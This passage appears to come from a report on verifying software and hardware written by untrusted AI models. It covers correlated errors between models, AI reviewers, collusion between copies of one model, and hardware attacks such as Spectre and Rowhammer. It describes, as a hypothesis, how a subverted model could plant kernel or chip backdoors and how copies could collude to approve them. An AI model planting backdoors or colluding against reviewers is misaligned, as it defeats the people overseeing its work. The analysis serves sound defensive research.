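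Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument to programs that come from two different processes. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one process are also hard for the other. A covariance can be negative, so programs from two sufficiently different processes could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Anyone choosing a second check therefore needs to know whether the same inputs are hard for the writers of both checks. Putting the writers in separate offices or chat sessions does not change which inputs are hard for them.

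### Models writing the same program

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million further inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

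Most of the affected programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead computed the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger. Using a different language hardly helped. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so the three sets must have been nearly the same.

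Voting still reduced failures on average. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. However, one very bad version accounts for much of the single-program average, and a voting group could fail on as many as 419 inputs.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit when it tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Five programs voting together raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independence would have given. When all five came from one model, they got only about a quarter of that gain. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on edge cases such as the largest permitted input, where a saboteur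 would probably look first.

### Models checking each other

Similar patterns appear when models answer questions or review work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

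The evidence on stronger models is mixed. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models. All these studies used models weaker than today's best, so the correlation between current models' failures could be higher or lower.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer seems to help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 files that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A third of the files were code. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Opus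 checking itself.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the verdicts. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team should measure the pair it intends to use instead of assuming that models from different developers make independent errors.

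### Comparing code from several models

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes using several models to guard against a malicious one. Each model writes a solution to the same request. Every other model then calculates how likely it would have been to write that solution, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and the system keeps the solution to which the others assign the highest probability. The other models should assign a low probability to a backdoor written by one subverted model.

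McDanel reports no experiment testing the proposal and states two assumptions it depends on. The models must have different origins, and the malicious change must be large compared with the whole piece of code, because the score is an average.

The second assumption fails for the backdoors that matter most in a kernel. Suppose a function has 1,000 tokens and one of them, such as the single equals sign in the wait4 backdoor, is 22,000 times less likely than the honest choice. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the function's average score changes by 10/1,000 = 0.01. Two honest solutions would probably differ by much more. The system could look for the most surprising token instead, but honest code also has surprising tokens, such as unusual names and constants.

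The method also favours mistakes that many models make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. A saboteur could use one of these common errors as the backdoor, and it would look normal to the other models.

Running the programs side by side and voting gives better protection. In the permission check with a secret number, if an attacker sends that number, the subverted version returns "yes" and the other two return "no". The majority vote denies access, and the disagreement reveals the backdoor when the attacker tries to use it. But the program that counts the votes becomes part of the TCB. Three whole kernels would also be hard to keep synchronized, because correct kernels may handle events in different orders. And voting can't stop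 one version from leaking a secret through timing. Voting suits small components with exact answers, such as a permission check or a proof checker.

### Shared origins and cooperation between copies

A team may not know whether two models share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

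Even unrelated developers collect much of their training data from the same public web. An attacker who poisons that data could put the same trigger into several companies' models. The models' errors might be only weakly correlated on ordinary work, but they would all fail together on code containing the trigger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that attackers can target whatever the models that write, defend and test software have in common.

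Copies of one model could cooperate on purpose without communicating. If training has given a model a hidden aim, every copy has it, so a copy that reviews code could recognise a flaw as the kind it would have planted itself and approve the code. The measured correlations don't apply to this case, because the models in those studies were trying to do the task.

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested a partial test in which a team mixes code with known backdoors into the reviewer's work and checks whether the reviewer reports them. A reviewer that approves the known backdoors is either incompetent or colluding, and the team can stop using it in either case. However, a colluding reviewer that can tell the team's examples from another copy's work would pass the test and still approve a real backdoor.

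Cooperation is harder when the check is a finished tool, such as a compiler or proof checker, because its author must have built in any help with hiding a flaw beforehand. But if the same model writes two compilers for diverse double-compiling (DDC), the copy writing the second can read the first and add a matching backdoor. Whether the checks are independent therefore depends heavily on the order in which people and models wrote the tools.

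### Where real differences can come from

| Source of difference | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tools older than capable models | Long builds, missing features | Dates and hashes rule out the model's involvement; programs from before language models often fail differently |
| A second proof system | A second proof and a second statement to check | The checkers have different designs, but nobody has measured how often they fail together |
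| Parts that people write without AI | Expert time | The same programming results, though people also share mistakes |
| Models from rival developers | Fees for another model | A modest fall in correlation, with mixed effects on joint errors |

The best measurements for the oldest tools come from Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They paired programs from 14 models with thousands of programs that people had submitted to a programming contest site before language models were common. A pair failed only if both programs failed on the same test.

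On one problem, with programs that failed about once in 100,000 tests, a pair of human-written programs failed 212 times less often than a single program, a pair of model-written programs 119 times less often, and a mixed pair 407 times less often. If the two programs in a pair had failed independently, the factor would have been about 100,000, far higher than even the mixed pair's. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. About three quarters of that problem's tests were hard for the human programmers but easy for the commercial models.

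These figures come from accidental errors on small contest problems, so they don't transfer to compilers. An old tool also helps against a saboteur because its developers can't have built in any help for the model. The model can still study the tool's source and exploit an accidental bug. But if the team picks one of several old compilers only after the code arrives, the model has to find a flaw that works with all of them.

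A second proof system makes a forged proof harder to write. The bug behind the Collatz disproof was in Lean's built-in rules for data types, which HOL4's checker doesn't have. But HOL4 can't read a Lean or Rocq proof, so a model would normally have to redo the kernel proof in HOL4. The xv6 proof took 102 days, and a second one would probably go faster because the abstractions are already known. People would then have to confirm that the two theorems mean the same thing. If both proofs used the official description of the RISC-V processor, an error in that description would affect both.

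People can write the smallest and most critical parts, such as the specification or the program that compares two binaries. One expert could also write a proof checker of a few hundred lines in the style of HOL Light. These people would have to work without AI assistance, because two programmers who ask the same model for help are no longer separate authors. Working without AI is becoming unusual, and Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their old programs don't represent how people write code today.

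Models from rival developers cost the least and are the easiest to use on every change, so they suit routine code review. They also protect against an insider who has tampered with one company's model. For the proof checker or the second compiler in DDC, an old or human-written tool is worth the extra work, since a single joint failure there could let any backdoor through. The team should run the two tools on different kinds of processor, because a fault in a shared processor could make both give the same wrong answer.

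## What can still go wrong below the proof, in the hardware?

Every proof about software relies on a machine model, a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices. In the xv6 proof, the model describes what each RISC-V instruction does to the registers and memory, and how the disk and console respond. If the model allows everything the real machine can do, a theorem about the model also holds for the real machine. This condition is refinement again, with the chip as the implementation, but for most chips nobody has proved it.

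A chip may do something the machine model rules out, such as changing a byte that no instruction wrote to. It may also reveal information the machine model doesn't include, such as how long an instruction took. An author who knows of such a difference can write code that is correct in the machine model but harmful on the chip, and the proof checker will rightly accept its proof of correctness.

### A lookup that leaks a key

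In the mailbox example, requiring the padding byte to be 0 closed one leak, but the author could obey that rule and still leak the key. While preparing the reply, the kernel could read a table entry whose position depends on the key. If all the entries are equal, the read doesn't affect the reply. In a machine model without caches, it has no other effect either, so both the refinement proof and a noninterference proof would succeed.

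A real processor keeps recently used data in a cache because main memory is slow. When a program looks up a table entry whose position depends on a secret key, the lookup brings that part of the table into the cache and pushes other data out. Another program may then find that some of its own data has become slower to read, and infer part of the key from that. Honest programmers have written such lookups too, so a planted one could easily pass for old-fashioned code. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered keys of the standard cipher AES from the timing of ordinary table lookups.

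Lau's MIT thesis *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026) traces timing leaks to the same cause as the padding leak. A processor's instruction set doesn't specify how long each instruction takes. This lets designers make chips faster, but it also allows a chip's timing to depend on a secret. The Orange Book of the 1980s asked only for informal analysis of timing leaks, because formal analysis was "beyond current technology".

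### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018, researchers announced two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that could extract secrets even when the software was correct. Lau writes that nearly every high-performance processor sold since the mid-1990s was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Fast processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. Suppose a kernel checks whether a requested position lies inside an array before it reads the array. The processor may predict that the check will pass and read the array before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it touched stays in the cache, and an attacker can learn about that data by timing later memory accesses. This attack, called Spectre, can leak secrets even if the check is proved correct.

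The Meltdown attack let programs read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second. Affected processors briefly let a program's instructions work with kernel data before enforcing the rule that forbids it. Kernel proofs assume that the processor enforces this rule, and these processors did enforce it for registers and memory.

Jonathan Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek measured in 2022 how much the defences slow programs. For programs that use the operating system heavily, the slowdown had fallen as much as tenfold, to about 3% on recent processors, because manufacturers had changed the hardware to fix the flaws whose defences slowed programs most. A JavaScript benchmark still ran about 20% slower with the defences on. Each defence targets particular attacks, and researchers have kept finding new attacks.

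### Time protection in seL4

The seL4 team wants to close timing channels in general. In *Time Protection* (2018), Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that the kernel control every part of the hardware whose state depends on what a program did. The kernel must either divide that part between programs or reset it when switching programs. Since a reset can take longer when a program has left more state to clear, the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program.

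Ordinary processors don't fully support this. The kernel can divide the large caches by choosing which memory each program gets, but the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no way to reset some of the smaller components. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), this made some timing channels impossible to close. Researchers at ETH Zurich, including Nils Wistoff, therefore added an instruction called `fence.t` to a RISC-V processor. It resets all of these smaller components inside a processor core and waits until a set time. They measured a slowdown of about 2%.

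Communication between programs has a higher overhead. Suppose a program may receive data from another but must not send any back. If they share memory, the receiver can still signal to the sender by choosing what to read, because its reads change what is in the cache. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents this, with an overhead of about 19% to 34% per page. A newer RISC-V cache that the kernel can clear in parts should make the copying unnecessary.

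Complete time protection also requires fixed time slots for each program. That may suit a control system but not a laptop, whose user decides from moment to moment what should run.

seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, its approach has no concept of time. A new proof doesn't need exact timings, though. It can treat the duration of each step as some unknown but fixed function of the hardware state that affects it:

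duration = *f*(state)

If that state is the same in two runs with different secrets, the durations are also the same, whatever *f* is. The team therefore has to prove which memory the kernel accesses and which leftover state it has reset.

Ordinary refinement doesn't carry this over to the C code, because the C code can produce the same results as its specification but touch other addresses. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) deals with this problem. The team first planned to record every address as the kernel touched it, but this broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places. It now fixes the permitted addresses in advance and aims to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside them. In September 2026, Sison described this proof as still in progress.

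The theorem will hold only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. An undocumented component that retains state would violate that assumption. On the seL4 developers' mailing list, someone signing as Gerwin points out that people can search a processor for undocumented features but can't know that they have found them all.

### Memory that changes without a write

In almost any machine model, writing to one address leaves all the others unchanged, and reading changes no memory. On real chips, repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells at a high rate can disturb the electric charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules in 2014 and caused errors in 110 of them.

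In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google took over a Linux machine from an ordinary program by using Rowhammer to flip bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. seL4's integrity theorem rules out such changes, but its proof assumes that memory works.

A hostile author could make the attack easier without violating the specification. A specification usually lets the kernel put a page table in any free memory, and the machine model doesn't describe which memory rows are neighbours. The author could therefore write a kernel that consistently puts page tables next to memory that an attacker controls, and the proof would still be valid.

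Kim's group proposed a cheap defence. Whenever the memory controller finishes with a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability *p*, which restores the charge. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during *N* uses is

(1 − *p*/2)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 100,000, this chance is about 2 × 10⁻²². In simulations, the defence slowed programs by 0.2% on average. But the guarantee depends on how many uses it takes to flip a bit. By 2020, some chips needed only 4,800 uses of each of the two neighbouring rows, or *N* = 9,600 in total. At the same *p*, the chance rises to about 1 in 120, so the controller would need a larger *p* and spend more time on refreshes.

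Manufacturers mostly chose defences whose details they kept secret. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google got past these defences in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 memory modules they tested, and took control of a machine in as little as 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack on their test machines, but slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 8.4%.

Adding Rowhammer to the machine model would help only if the hardware already limited the bit flips. If any bit could flip at any time, the kernel could turn into any other program, and nothing useful would be provable.

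### Altered chips and hidden processors

A kernel proof also assumes that the chip matches its manual. A hardware trojan, which is a backdoor built into the circuit, breaks that assumption. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan manufactured a processor with a trojan whose trigger could be as small as a single logic gate. The trigger slowly collected charge when a program performed an unlikely sequence of operations, and the trojan then gave that program the kernel's privileges. Ordinary tests would almost never set it off. Even a kernel with no backdoor of its own and a correct proof could not prevent this attack.

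Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and looked for 40 differences between the chips and altered versions of their design files. They found 37, with about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million components. Inspectors have to grind a chip down to photograph it, so they can check only a sample of the chips. The comparison also can't find a trojan that was in the design from the start.

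Another defence is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the buyer sets up after delivery, so nobody at the factory can know which part of the chip will hold the bit that controls privileges. But Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose estimated in 2007 that circuits built from an FPGA's basic logic needed about 35 times the area and 14 times the power of a dedicated chip, and ran three to five times slower.

A processor can change after it is sold, because manufacturers fix faults by updating its microcode, the internal code that controls how some instructions work. In 2025 Google researchers showed that they could write their own updates for several generations of AMD processors, because AMD's signature check was flawed. One of their updates made the instruction for random numbers always return 4. AMD has since fixed the check. The attack required full control of the operating system, which outsiders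 rarely have but whoever writes the kernel has from the start. A proof can rule out such an update if its model of the machine describes how the kernel loads microcode.

Many computers also contain a management processor, a small second computer that can run while the main one is switched off. In 2017 researchers found that Intel's remote management software checked only as many characters of a login response as the visitor had sent, so an empty response always matched. This firmware runs outside the kernel, so no kernel proof covers it. A team can avoid the risk by choosing a machine without a management processor, though that rules out most ordinary servers.

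### Proofs that reach the circuit

People can narrow the gap by proving that a chip's design matches the machine model, which requires a precise description of the instruction set. The official RISC-V description is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and people can run it as a simulator or translate it for proof assistants. Such descriptions contain mistakes too, including one that the xv6 work exposed. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) reports that another formal description came with 131 machine-checked lemmas, but running the official RISC-V tests was still essential for catching misreadings in it.

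AI agents have now verified a whole small processor, PicoRV32, against the Sail description. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-TheoremV*, translated both into Lean. PicoRV32 takes several clock cycles to execute each instruction, whereas Sail describes an instruction as one step. To connect the two, the agents devised an intermediate version that executes one instruction at a time, tested it on random inputs, and proved that it matched both the processor and the Sail description. The agents also found a bug in how PicoRV32 handles FENCE, an instruction that controls the order of memory accesses. A kernel proof that relied on FENCE working as Sail describes might not have held on that chip.

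Fast processors rearrange memory accesses, which makes their order difficult to reason about even without bugs. Suppose one core writes 1 to *x* and then 1 to *y*, both initially 0. A second core that reads *y* and then *x* may get *y* = 1 but *x* = 0. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, proved that a design with any number of cores rearranges accesses only in ways that a formal RISC-V description permits. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The researchers controlled the specifications, and in one step compared about 500 lines of AI-written definitions with the published originals by hand.

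For timing, a chip needs a leakage contract, which lists everything that may affect how long a program takes. Correnson, Zeng and Hofmann (2026), in *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs*, note that somebody must prove that the processor leaks no more than the contract allows. For example, if a multiplier can finish early when an input is zero, the contract must list whether an input is zero, and programmers must keep secrets out of the multiplier. Lau proved that a pipelined processor satisfies such a contract and combined this with a proof about an encryption program. The result is one theorem about what the circuit reveals in each clock cycle, and a reader doesn't have to trust the contract. The work also showed that the contract had failed to treat certain writes to interrupt settings as public.

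Lau also proved isolation for a multicore design. The specification describes each protected program as running on its own machine, connected to the others only by permitted messages. Programs that share a chip must behave as if they were on those separate machines, so the theorem also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they work through the digital circuit.

At MIT, Anish Athalye, Kaashoek, Nickolai Zeldovich and others have verified complete security devices, which are small computers that keep a key and do one job with it. Their proofs compare the real device with an emulator that can use the device's specification but can't see its secrets. If the emulator can produce the same signals on every wire in every clock cycle, an attacker who watches the wires learns nothing beyond what the specification reveals. They used their Parfait system (2024) to verify a certificate-signing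 device with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description against a 40-line specification.

| Work | What the proof covers | Timing leaks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfait | Four small security devices, with their software | Yes | Power use and physical tampering |
| Lau | Simple processors that run instructions in order | Yes | Power use, heat and radiation |
| Cao and colleagues | The PicoRV32 processor | No | Errors in translating the circuit into Lean |
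| Lee and Kang | Processors that rearrange instructions | No | Caches and some common optimisations |

Parfait's approach suits devices such as one that keeps the signing key for software updates. None of these designs comes close to a server processor. None of the proofs extend below the circuit description, so Rowhammer and a trojan added at the factory remain possible. In *Granite* (2026), which presents part of Lau's work, even the program that prints the finished circuit in a standard hardware language is a trusted component.

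### Chips designed by AI

If an AI model also designs the processor, the buyer can no longer treat the chip as evidence from an independent source. Designing processors with AI is becoming practical. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that an agent from the startup Verkor produced a processor layout in 12 hours. The layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could build it as it was.

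Architect Labs reported in *Redwood* (2026) that AI had designed a chip for running AI models in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. AI also generated the tests, formal proofs and firmware. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, covers another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, whose published results come from tests before manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing AI agents took five weeks to get a verified system from the application to a chip submitted for manufacture.

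AI agents are still unreliable at harder chip design work. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent scored 16.6% on a new, deliberately difficult benchmark.

A model that designed both a chip and a kernel could split a backdoor between them. The chip might treat one rare combination of register values differently, and a harmless-looking line in the kernel could produce that combination. Tests would probably miss it, as they missed the accidental fault in Intel's Pentium processor in the 1990s, which affected about one in nine billion random divisions. A proof that the chip matches its Sail description covers every combination, so it would expose the chip's half of the backdoor if that half changed a result. If it changed only the chip's timing, the buyer would also need a leakage proof.

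### Can a proof bind a physical machine?

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proofs are the only way to guarantee control over very capable AI. Even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do what physics forbids. They wanted to extend proof-carrying code to the physical world, with hardware that detects tampering and runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets the owner's requirements.

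In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, so it can establish facts only about an approximation of a physical system, and that approximation may fail over time. Anyone can check a mathematical proof from a copy, but somebody has to inspect a machine to check a claim about it. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such proofs much easier soon enough to matter, and thought that the most serious threats were too complex to model. For instance, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body.

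One commenter with experience in chip design agreed with Dickson, saying that engineers prove small parts correct but rely on random tests for the whole chip. Others answered that engineers already have reasons to believe a whole chip works, that AI could turn those reasons into a proof, and that each proof has to be done only once. The PicoRV32 result favours this answer, at least for small processors.

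Dickson's point about complexity matters little for a kernel on a known chip, because engineers design processors to behave like simple mathematical objects and the theorem doesn't have to predict what people or living cells will do. The point about approximation matters a great deal. When the seL4 team completed its confidentiality proof in 2013, nobody had publicly described Rowhammer or Meltdown, and most of the affected machines were already in use or in development. The hardware also needs inspection, because a proof can't show that a particular chip has no trojan or that its microcode is still the original.

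Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a proof greatly restricts an untrusted author, even without a guarantee about the physical machine. A model that writes only the kernel can't add a trojan to a chip that already exists. It can only exploit differences between how the chip behaves and how the proof assumes it behaves, and the buyer can choose a chip with fewer of them. For example, the Raspberry Pi computers on sale in January 2018 were much slower than servers, but they were immune to both Meltdown and Spectre because their simple processors didn't run instructions speculatively.
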